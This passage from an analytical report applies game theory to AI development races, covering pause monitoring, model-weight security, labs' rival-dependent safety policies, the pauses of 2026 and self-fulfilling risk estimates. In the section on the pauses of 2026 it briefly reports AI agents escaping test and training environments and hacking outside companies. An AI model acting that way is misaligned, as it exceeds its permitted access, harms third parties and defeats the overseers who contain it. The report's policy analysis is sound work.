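Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost is rising, citing open letters, government actions and opinion polls. This evidence shows that researchers and the public are worried, but the model treats each state as a single actor with one view of the cost. The officials who would decide on a pause may judge the cost differently. For example, a leader facing an election may care more about next year's economy than about a catastrophe in ten years.

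*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion about the role of the cost, finding that a worse disaster does not make a state any less willing to deploy. The paper contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A first strike with a probability π of disarming the enemy, a cost *I* and retaliation damage *D* is worthwhile only if the prize is worth at least

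(*I* + (1 − π) × *D*) ÷ π

If π is 0.5 and *I* is 10, doubling the damage from 100 to 200 raises the required prize from 120 to 220. A nuclear power that waits avoids this damage, but in the paper's AI race, a state that waits does not make a catastrophe any less likely.

In the simplified example, suppose a state that pauses alone has no chance of winning, instead of 20%. Against a racing rival, it gets −0.15*C* from pausing and 0.425 − 0.15*C* from racing. The expected loss from catastrophe is the same either way, so racing is better by 0.425 however large *C* is. A joint pause could still hold if *C* were above about 2.3, but no state would pause alone. Whether fear of catastrophe can stop a race therefore depends partly on whether one state's pause reduces the risk while its rival keeps racing.

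Other papers build the answer into the payoffs more directly. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a state's security as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Under this formula, a state that pauses alone always loses security, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. But the formula has no term for a catastrophe. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing is in a state's interest, partly because racing makes the state's opponents more likely to race too. The paper also advises readers to rely on the order of its payoffs rather than the exact numbers. This is sensible, although in the simplified example even the order changes when *C* passes 1.5.

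### Monitoring a pause

Each state or lab also needs to know whether its rival has stopped. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance until they choose to stop for good. Further progress raises profits but risks a disaster that ends both firms. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where the gain from overtaking a stopped rival no longer justifies the risk. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and prefer to stop too.

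If news that a firm has stopped racing arrives slowly, there can also be an equilibrium in which both firms race until disaster strikes. In one numerical example, this equilibrium exists when the average delay is more than 15 periods. Disaster strikes after one period of racing on average, so even very slow monitoring would rule out this equilibrium. But this result assumes that each firm is certain the other is rational.

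Faster monitoring can backfire when firms doubt that their rivals are rational. With the same numbers, suppose each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational and a 92% chance that the rival will never stop.

| Average delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped | What rational firms do |
| --- | --- |
| More than about 2.3 periods | Either stop together at once or race until disaster |
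| Between about 0.6 and 2.3 periods | Race until disaster |
| Less than about 0.6 periods | Probably stop, because it pays to stop first |

Even if the firms have agreed to stop together, each can continue until it sees that the other has stopped. A firm loses less by waiting when it learns sooner that its rival has stopped, so a shorter delay makes the agreement break down. The delay must be shorter still before a firm gains by stopping first and relying on a rational rival to follow. In this example, an inspection scheme would therefore do harm if it cut the delay from three periods to one, but would help if it cut the delay to half a period.

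In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model firms that can slow down and speed up again. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their most advanced systems until release, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. This supports openness about internal systems, whereas the model by Armstrong and colleagues often favours secrecy. Teams in that model choose their safety level once, so they can use information about a rival only to decide how much risk to take. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can also use such information to reward restraint and respond to a breach.

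*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies a similar idea to a pause agreed by two states, where the follower starts six months behind. Both stop advancing their AI systems but continue safety research, and each pays to monitor the other for secret advances. The agreement can last as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either state gains from the pause.

A pause needs more monitoring the longer it lasts, because the states keep adding computing power and a state that cheated could advance faster. The follower would need 12 months to catch the leader at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months after 24 months. In Gan's example, monitoring becomes too expensive in month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months.

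| Change to the example | How long the pause can last |
| --- | --- |
| None | 18.9 months |
| Both states commit to verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |

All of these fall well short of the five-year pause proposed by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A risk model that gave the agreement the same chance of collapse every year would miss this decline and how long cheaper monitoring could delay it. The dates are less reliable than the pattern because Gan assumes the states' payoffs and takes several inputs from an illustrative scenario. Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium throughout, so the model gives the longest time a pause could last, not a forecast that one will happen.

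### Protecting model weights

The *weights* of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some developers have committed to protecting their weights against criminal groups and insiders, while others have made no public commitment. Data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. As of December 2025, there was no confirmed public case of weight theft.

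A lab's decision to pay for security may depend on what other labs do, as it does for airlines that transfer luggage to one another. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) found that, for a wide range of costs and risks, any number of identical firms have two equilibria, one in which every firm invests in security and one in which none does. In some cases, a firm's incentive to invest falls towards zero as the number of unprotected firms grows.

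The same thing can happen with weights if labs have similar models and a theft from any of them hurts them all, for instance by enabling a major attack that turns the public against AI. In the following example, with invented numbers, every lab loses 100 points if there is a theft. Thieves succeed against an unprotected lab 40% of the time, independently of other labs, and never against a protected one.

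| Number of other labs without protection | Value to a lab of protecting its own weights |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 40 |
| 1 | 24 |
| 2 | 14.4 |
| 3 | 8.6 |
| 4 | 5.2 |

With two labs and a protection cost of 30 points, each lab protects its weights only if the other does, so there are two equilibria. The chance of a theft is zero if both labs protect their weights and 64% if neither does. A model that gave each lab an independent 50% chance of investing would put the chance of a theft at 36%, which matches neither equilibrium. It also would not show that a small subsidy of 7 points, which reduces the cost to 23, would lead each lab to protect its weights whatever the other did.

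*Interdependent Security* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2004) gives conditions under which a small group can tip everyone from the bad equilibrium to the good one. With five labs and a cost of 20, a rule that made three protect their weights would be enough. Each of the other two would face only one unprotected lab, so protection would be worth 24 points to it, above the cost of 20. If the rule covered only two labs, the other three would stay unprotected.

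Like a chance node, this calculation treats thefts as independent events, but a spy agency would look for the weakest target. *Interdependent Defense Games* (2012) extends the airline model to deliberate attackers. If the agency can attack only one lab and always chooses an unprotected one, a lab that protects itself sends the agency to another lab. Protection is then worth nothing to a lab while any other lab is unprotected, and 40 points once all the others are protected. The subsidy of 7 points would no longer work, and the rule would have to cover four of the five labs instead of three.

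The advice changes again if a theft hurts only the lab that loses its weights. If neither lab is protected, each has a 20% chance of being the victim, so protection is worth 20 points to a lab even if the other does nothing. At a cost of 15, both labs would pay for it without any help. If the damage were shared, both could stay unprotected at the same cost. Kunreuther and Heal likewise distinguish airline security from protection against ordinary theft, and warn that insurance and liability may not be enough when risks are shared. They suggest regulation, taxes or coordination through an industry association.

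The theft of a lab's model weights would probably harm both the lab, which would lose its lead over competitors, and other people, because the thief could misuse the model. A regulator deciding whether to subsidise security therefore needs to know how much of the loss would fall on the lab, and whether the thief could get nearly the same capabilities from other labs' models, including any with public weights.

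## Evidence that labs and governments respond to one another

Giving racing a fixed probability causes little error in a risk model if labs and governments barely react to one another. In the two-lab example, where the probability of racing starts at 20%, the safety tool increases the risk only if it raises that probability above 50%. Nobody can run an experiment to measure how strongly real labs react, so the evidence comes from what labs have written, what labs and governments have done, and how people behave when they play these roles in an exercise.

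### Safety policies that depend on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the safeguards the company requires for models with dangerous capabilities. If another developer builds or releases such a model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements in that area. The framework covers "High" capability, which significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage), and "Critical" capability, which brings a new kind of threat.

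OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the other developer has done. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

OpenAI's stated reason is that a rival's poorly guarded system raises the risk for everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. Suppose 100 people want an AI system's help with a cyberattack, and OpenAI's safeguards stop 90 of them. If 80 of those 90 can get the same help from a rival's system, the safeguards prevent only 10 attacks but cost OpenAI as much as before.

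OpenAI included the last condition to avoid a race to the bottom. The condition prevents OpenAI from making its safeguards weaker than a careless rival's, but lets it lower them almost to the rival's level. Suppose two labs have safeguards rated 8 out of 10 and a third releases a system rated 3. If the first two have the same clause, each may lower its safeguards to just above 3, unless the condition about overall risk stops them sooner. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared.

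Competitors also affect OpenAI's ordinary release decisions. When its safety advisory group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. A risk model should therefore have an arrow from rivals' releases to OpenAI's safeguards. The strength of the arrow is harder to judge, because OpenAI says in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* only that it "may adjust" its requirements.

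Anthropic went further in 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's original policy, from September 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own.

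Anthropic explains its policy change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic added that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. It was therefore responding to what it expected rivals to do. A modeller who looked only for a rival's action before each policy change would miss this kind of response.

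Anthropic (2026) gave reasons besides rivalry for its new policy. It said that tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that the political climate was hostile to regulation, and that one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. It also cited the research organisation RAND, which judged that security against the most capable state attackers is not currently possible. But Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Commenters on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* disagreed about whether such commitments had ever implied that a lab would pause alone.

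The new policy includes three commitments that depend on competitors.

| What Anthropic has strong evidence of | What it commits to do |
| --- | --- |
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and no competitor is close | Make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed while it still has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed |
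| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Anthropic does not commit in any row to delay when a close competitor has weak safeguards, which is when a race is most likely. The middle row resembles the equilibrium in which both labs are Careful, since each lab's care depends on the other's. But if two labs had this rule and neither could verify the other's safeguards, neither would have to delay, even if both were careful. Outside inspection could trigger the commitment without changing what either lab wants. Anthropic kept its appendix on competitors in the version of 8 July 2026.

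Google DeepMind included a similar caveat in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, noting that some safeguards benefit society much less if only one company adopts them, and that its own adoption may depend on whether others adopt them too. Because three leading labs have set conditions like these, it is hard to defend a model that assigns each lab an independent probability of adopting safeguards.

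### Copying upwards

Labs can also respond by raising their standards. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its 2023 policy. The timing alone does not prove that they copied it, and Anthropic has an interest in the claim. But OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its framework that two of its required reports parallel Anthropic's policy, and in another it credits Meta's framework with helping to shape its criteria for choosing which capabilities to track.

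In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes one way labs respond to one another. New recruits tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, and those companies then take more interest in it. Amodei also rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster, because the choices of developers and governments change the risk. That is a sound objection to giving a developer a probability for its own choices. His evidence that other companies respond strongly is much weaker, since it consists of his own account of hiring.

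According to GovAI, the labs' frameworks served as a foundation for rules in California, New York and the European Union. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published another framework explaining how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. In under three years, the labs' policies had influenced the law, and the law had influenced what a lab published. A risk model could leave out most of this loop if it covered one year, but not if it covered five.

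### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked outside companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By the end of the month more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework that could slow development. The signatories said competitive pressure prevented any lab from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the labs' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, as the game theorists do.

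OpenAI then slowed down alone. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. The company gave two main reasons, neither of which concerned a competitor: the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have Critical hacking capability.

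The slowdown was limited. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model did meet the Critical threshold and needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI released the model two days later. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped a training environment, and later said the pause had come "at a real competitive cost".

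These pauses show that a lab can stop alone for a few weeks despite competition. They are weak evidence about longer pauses, which would give up more of a lab's lead. In the two-lab example, where the prize is worth 100 points, a two-week pause that lowered a lab's chance of winning by 1 percentage point would reduce its expected payoff by about 1 point. A six-month pause that lowered the chance by 15 percentage points would reduce it by about 15 points. A lab could reasonably accept the short pause but refuse the long one unless there were an agreement, so a risk model needs separate probabilities for them.

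Executives' statements are a poor guide to which pauses they would accept. On 6 September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Constantin (2026) points out in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* that the company reported the same day that its researchers were using 3.1 days of AI agents' work for every day of their own. In Mowshowitz's summary (2026, *An Alien Mind*), Pachocki is willing to hold back alone when needed but believes that OpenAI cannot solve the problem alone.

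When Amodei called for slower progress later that month, Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind agreed within hours, according to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026). Trent, a critic, considers Amodei's call self-serving. The three were reacting to a rival, but agreeing required no sacrifice from them.

On 30 November OpenAI proposed shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, so that cautious labs would not fall behind. It did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. The same day, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

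When two labs make announcements on the same day, they may be responding to the same events rather than to each other. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) cites a source who said the Hugging Face incident had started a broader shift in thinking at the AI labs.

Two labs' pauses can be strongly correlated even if neither lab responds to the other. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a serious incident happens in 20% of quarters, and that each lab pauses with a probability of 90% after an incident and 5% otherwise, whatever the other does. Each lab then pauses in 22% of quarters, and both pause in about 16%. In quarters when one lab pauses, the other does so about 75% of the time, but only because incidents affect both. If a government made one lab pause, the other's probability of pausing would stay at 22%, though a government relying on the correlation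 might expect the other lab to probably pause too.

### Reactions between governments

Governments respond to labs as well as to each other. In February 2026, Anthropic complained of an anti-regulatory climate in Washington. In April, it revealed that its unreleased Mythos model could find and exploit long-hidden flaws in widely used software. According to Axios, this disclosure pushed the Trump administration into an unprecedented role as the industry's gatekeeper. A modeller who had set a low probability of federal intervention in February would soon have had to raise it.

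Governments have reacted to one another most clearly over computer chips and the minerals needed to make them. On 2 December 2024 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of the high-bandwidth memory used in AI chips and added 140 entities to its trade blacklist. The next day China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

On 29 September 2025 the US Commerce Department extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already on it. On 9 October China greatly expanded its export controls on rare earths, including case-by-case review of exports for some advanced chips and for AI with military uses. The next day President Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. Trump and President Xi Jinping met on 30 October, and each side then suspended its latest controls for a year.

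China officially justified its controls on national security grounds, but its Commerce Ministry also complained publicly about the new American restrictions. The one-day gap between the American restrictions and China's controls in 2024 suggests that Chinese officials had prepared their response in advance. An influence diagram would represent such a plan as a decision rule. A chance node that gave China a fixed yearly probability of restricting minerals would be badly wrong in a year when Washington was considering new chip controls.

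Even between the US and China, governments have motives other than responding to each other. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 AI chips to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the revenue. That decision had at least as much to do with money as with Chinese policy. The two governments can also retaliate over trade while cooperating on safety, which a single node for "relations with China" would hide. Amodei praises the White House for steps in September 2026 towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but urges it to keep its chip controls.

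Britain may wait for other countries to agree on principles for AI before it passes a dedicated AI law. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI, and said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek one. According to Business Quarter, he indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September.

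This could be a real condition or a convenient reason for delay, depending on whether Britain would pass a bill soon after other countries reached an agreement. If it would, a model needs an arrow from the negotiations to the British bill. If domestic politics would delay the bill anyway, a fixed low probability for the next year is adequate.

### Wargames and tabletop exercises

Researchers can also observe reactions by asking people to play labs and governments. In one such exercise, Intelligence Rising, teams act as states and AI companies and decide on policy and research, while facilitators work out the consequences. In 2024 Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues reported facilitators' lessons from 43 games over four years. They found that races were destabilising, and that international agreements emerged repeatedly but were often fragile. They also found that cybersecurity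 was critical to how games developed, and that unexpected crises could change their course.

This supports giving labs and governments the ability to respond in risk models, but it is weak evidence of how often real ones would race. The 43 games shared a design and were partly meant to teach participants about AI governance, so they are not 43 independent observations. Even if they were, an outcome that never occurred in them could still have a probability of up to about 7% (3 ÷ 43, a standard approximation for a 95% upper limit). Players also have no investors or voters to answer to, and someone asked to play a rival superpower may act out a stereotype.

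Using tabletop exercises as evidence also risks circularity. The AI Futures Project drew on about 25 of them for *AI 2027*, its scenario of a race between the United States and China. A modeller who takes a probability of racing from the scenario is partly using the assumptions of the people who designed and played the exercises. Exercises are more useful for finding responses that a modeller has overlooked, such as stealing a rival's model instead of trying to outpace it.

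### Which choices to treat as fixed

Several factors keep labs from changing course, whatever their rivals do. According to Axios, roughly 40% of the American stock market's value depends on expectations about AI, so investors could lose a great deal if development slowed. Amodei also considers a halt to AI development both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. Some safeguards are also not yet possible for any company, however strong the pressure from competitors.

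For a model that covers about a year, the evidence supports different treatments for different choices.

| Choice | What it seems to respond to | Reasonable treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A lab stops frontier development alone for a year | Little, short of a change in its view of the danger | Chance node with a low, fixed probability |
| A lab pauses alone for a few weeks | Its own incidents and test results | Chance node that depends on incidents |
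| A lab sets the safeguards for a new model | Test results, the law and rivals' releases | Decision node, or probabilities recalculated for each policy |
| The United States or China changes its export controls | The other's controls, sometimes within days, and commercial interests | Decision node |
| A national legislature passes a major AI law | Domestic politics, and sometimes foreign agreements | Chance node, unless the client can influence the vote |
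| A lab secures its weights against the most capable states | Technical limits and government help | Chance node with a very low, fixed probability |

These treatments apply only to labs and governments other than the client, and they depend on the period the model covers. Anthropic's original commitment to pause lasted 29 months, so a five-year model that treated it as fixed in September 2023 would have been wrong for more than half of its span.

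## When a published risk estimate changes the risk

Labs and governments respond to one another, and they may also respond to a published risk estimate, which makes the estimate reflexive. A high figure turns out too high if it frightens labs into slowing down, but it could turn out too low if it convinces each lab that its rivals are about to race. A modeller who wants to publish an accurate figure therefore has to allow for how readers will respond to it.

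### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating estimates

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Merton (1948) imagined a sound bank in 1932 that failed because a false rumour of insolvency led depositors to rush to withdraw their money. Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy, a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it come true. In another of his examples, two nations believe war between them is inevitable, so they answer each other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, and the growing stockpiles help to bring the war about. Forecasting a natural event, such as the return of Halley's comet, has no such effect.

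The opposite case is a *self-defeating* estimate, which leads people to act in ways that make it false. Merton mentioned this case only in a footnote, calling it the "suicidal prophecy". If a traffic service predicts that a road will be clear, drivers may switch to it and congest it. Brown and Cox's terrorist, who avoids the attacks that the government ranks as most likely, makes the ranking wrong in the same way.

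In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, Biggs (2011) proposes a narrower definition that requires at least some of the people involved to misunderstand what is happening. Merton's depositors think the bank was failing all along. British drivers, by contrast, know that they keep left only because everyone else does, so Biggs does not count the rule of the road as a self-fulfilling prophecy.

An AI race may be closer to the rule of the road, which each driver follows because the others do. The lab employees who signed the petition of July 2026 said that competition prevented any lab from slowing down alone. Better information can stop a process that rests on a misunderstanding, but labs that already understand why they are racing need some assurance that the others will slow down too.

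### Whether any published figure can prove correct

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic theory and statistics alone could not produce reliable economic forecasts, because any authoritative forecast would change the economy. Two papers from 1954 partly answered him. Grunberg and Modigliani studied prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon studied election forecasts, which may draw voters towards the leader or the underdog. They found that at least one possible forecast would stay true after publication if the outcome has upper and lower limits and changes continuously with the forecast.

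Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give a simple version of the proof. It compares the published risk, *r*, with the true risk after people have read that figure, *R*(*r*). Risk cannot be below 0% or above 100%, so *R*(*r*) is at least *r* when *r* is 0% and at most *r* when *r* is 100%. If *R*(*r*) never jumps as *r* rises from 0% to 100%, then *R*(*r*) = *r* for at least one published figure.

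Suppose that the risk of catastrophe is 30% if labs race and 5% if they do not, and that published warnings restrain them. The chance of racing is 1 − 2*r*, so it falls from 100% when the published risk is zero to 40% when the published risk is 30%. The true risk is then

0.30 × (1 − 2*r*) + 0.05 × 2*r* = 0.30 − 0.5*r*

Only *r* = 20% proves correct. A modeller who publishes 30%, the risk if labs race, brings the true risk down to 15%.

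Now suppose that warnings make the labs more likely to race, so that the chance of racing is 2*r*. The same calculation gives a true risk of 0.05 + 0.5*r*, and the correct figure to publish is 10%. Publishing 30% raises the true risk to 20%.

| Labs' response to a published risk *r* | True risk after publication | Figure that proves correct | True risk if the modeller publishes 30% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
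| Restraint: chance of racing is 1 − 2*r* | 0.30 − 0.5*r* | 20% | 15% |
| Spur: chance of racing is 2*r* | 0.05 + 0.5*r* | 10% | 20% |
| Threshold: labs race exactly when *r* is below 10% | 30% if *r* is below 10%, otherwise 5% | None | 5% |

A published estimate of 30% is too high in every row, even though publishing it lowers the risk when labs respond with restraint and raises it when they respond by pressing ahead. Comparing a forecast with the outcome is therefore not enough to tell whether publishing it raised or lowered the risk.

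No single figure is correct in the bottom row because the true risk falls from 30% to 5% when the published estimate rises from 9% to 10%. The labs race if the modeller publishes 9% and hold back if the modeller publishes 10%.

A lab may well have a threshold like this, but a forecaster seldom knows where it is. Suppose the labs race whenever the published risk is below some threshold, and the forecaster considers every value between 0% and 50% equally likely. The chance that the labs race is then 1 − 2*r*, the formula for restraint, so 20% is correct again, but only given what the forecaster knows. Someone who knew the threshold would put the risk at either 30% or 5%.

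### What the forecaster has to know

The proof establishes that a correct figure exists. To find it, the forecaster must know how people would respond to every possible forecast, including how far they would believe it, as Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*. If the labs in the restraint example take warnings only half as seriously, so that the chance of racing is 1 − *r*, the correct figure is 24%. If the forecaster publishes 20% instead, the true risk will be 25%.

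Continuity may also fail where one would expect it. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that a statistically correct public prediction about markets under uncertainty may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

There can also be more than one correct figure. In the two-lab example without the safety tool, a lab does better by being Careful only if it puts the chance of a Fast rival below 10%. If a forecaster publishes that chance and both labs believe it, a figure below 10% makes both labs Careful and a figure above 10% makes both Fast, so 0% and 100% would both prove correct. At exactly 10%, neither option is better for the labs, so that figure could also prove correct. These three figures match the game's three equilibria. A forecaster who publishes 20%, thinking it a moderate estimate,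 makes a race certain and raises the risk of catastrophe to 30%.

Palacio-Vera calls people who do what they expect others to do "trackers", and those who do the opposite "hermits". The two labs are trackers, like depositors in a bank run. He finds that in a group of trackers, a forecaster whom everyone fully believes can make a public prediction come true, even if nobody could have predicted the outcome privately. The main obstacle is that people may not believe the forecaster. A government therefore has some power to coordinate the labs on one outcome, but if it misjudges how they will read an announcement, it could lead them both to race.

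### Accurate forecasts and high-scoring ones

Machine-learning researchers face the same problem when a program's predictions change the behaviour it predicts. If a website predicts that a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, the visitor is more likely to watch it. Perdomo and colleagues founded the study of such cases, known as *performative prediction*, in 2020.

A published prediction is *stable* if no other prediction would score better on the outcomes that follow its publication. It is *optimal* if it scores best when each prediction is judged on the outcomes that publishing it would produce. The two coincide when predictions don't affect outcomes, but Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) warn in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that a stable prediction can otherwise be far from optimal.

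In the restraint example, a forecast that overstates the risk gets a better average score than the stable forecast. A common scoring method takes the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting a catastrophe as 1 and no catastrophe as 0, so lower scores are better. The stable forecast is 20%, and its average score is 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16. The optimal forecast is 27.5%, which lowers the true risk to 16.25%. It is about 11 points too high, but its average score is about 0.149.

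Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain this by dividing the score into learning, which means fitting the world as it is, and steering, which means changing the world so that it is easier to predict. If the labs kept behaving as they do when the forecast is 20%, raising the forecast to 27.5% would worsen the score from 0.160 to 0.166. But the higher forecast frightens the labs, so catastrophes become rarer. Because rare events are easier to predict, this improves the score by more than the higher forecast would otherwise have worsened it.

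When warnings spur the labs on, the best-scoring forecast is 0%. The true risk is then 5%, and the average score is 0.05, compared with 0.09 for the accurate forecast of 10%. A forecaster who cared only about this score would announce that there was no danger. In both examples the best-scoring forecast also happens to reduce the risk. But a catastrophe that is certain to happen is also easy to predict, so in other cases a government that pays modellers by their accuracy could reward them for making one inevitable.

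A forecaster who does not know how labs respond might try to find the stable figure by trial and error, each year publishing the previous year's true risk as the new estimate. This is a best case, because in practice nobody observes the true risk directly. The method works in the restraint example. If the first estimate is 30%, the true risks in successive years are 15%, 22.5%, 18.75% and 20.6%, and each error is half the size of the one before.

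It works because labs respond mildly. For squared error, the general condition that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe is that a one-point change in the published figure must change the true risk by less than one point. Suppose instead that labs are certain to race if the published risk is 10% or less, certain not to if it is 20% or more, and steadily less likely to in between. The correct figure is then about 15.7%. A forecaster who starts close by, at 15%, next publishes 17.5%, 11.3%, 26.9% and 5%, then alternates between 30% and 5% forever. Frequent updates, which the previous sections recommended for tracking current risk, would make matters worse here.

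### Attention and decisions

Most of the evidence on how labs and governments respond to published risk estimates concerns whether they pay attention, rather than whether they change their plans. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of researchers in signing a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, without giving a probability. The president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, quoted it in a speech that September. But the Commission had proposed its AI law more than two years earlier, and the labs whose heads had signed kept building more capable systems. Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read the scenario *AI 2027*, but that doesn't show that it changed any policy.

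The warnings of September 2026 had far more readers. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, wrote on X that the leading labs were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the odds of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported over 110 million views of Coxon's post.

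Both the numbers and the form of the warning had precedents. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, had already estimated the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, and Elon Musk had gone as high as 20%. According to Fortune (2026), Jan Leike's nearly identical resignation post from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, about a sixteenth as many as Coxon's drew within days. The effect of an estimate evidently depends on who publishes it and when, as well as on the figure. This makes the effect hard to model with a formula such as 1 − 2*r*, because the same *r* can produce very different responses.

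The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits the resignation with bringing three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind the same bill. A senator risks something by supporting a bill, so this is better evidence of a political reaction than a speech would be, but the bill is still some way from becoming law.

On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on AI safety. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its commitments as voluntary. The accord came three weeks after the warnings, but *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) presents it as Washington's response to a run of AI safety failures. These included the escape of OpenAI's agents in the summer, which would have put pressure on the White House even if Hubinger had never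 published a risk estimate.

The labs' conduct changed little in the weeks that followed. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) described the companies as going "full speed ahead" while they practically begged for regulation or a global pause. On the day of the accord, OpenAI launched a range of more autonomous products. It also said it would delay selling shares to the public until it could make "confident safety decisions", while reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. OpenAI's two-week training pause came before the warnings, so it was not a response to them.

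Polls measure the public's reaction more precisely, but the apparent changes are small. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports that 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% a month earlier. The poll's margin of error was 3 points. If the earlier poll was about the same size, the margin for the difference is about 4 points, so the rise could be due to chance.

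Longer-run figures suggest that readers respond differently to the same warnings. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of American liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. A risk model with a single response to published estimates would average the two groups together, but a government's response presumably depends on which group it listens to.

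Public opinion leans towards restraint. In the Reuters poll, 55% thought slowing AI development would be good, 13% thought it would be bad, and 73% put safe development ahead of keeping a lead over other countries. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* reported in November that the midterm elections had favoured candidates who back AI regulation. Voters' decisions are hard to attribute to extinction estimates, though, because Americans were already turning against AI over jobs, electricity bills and data centres.

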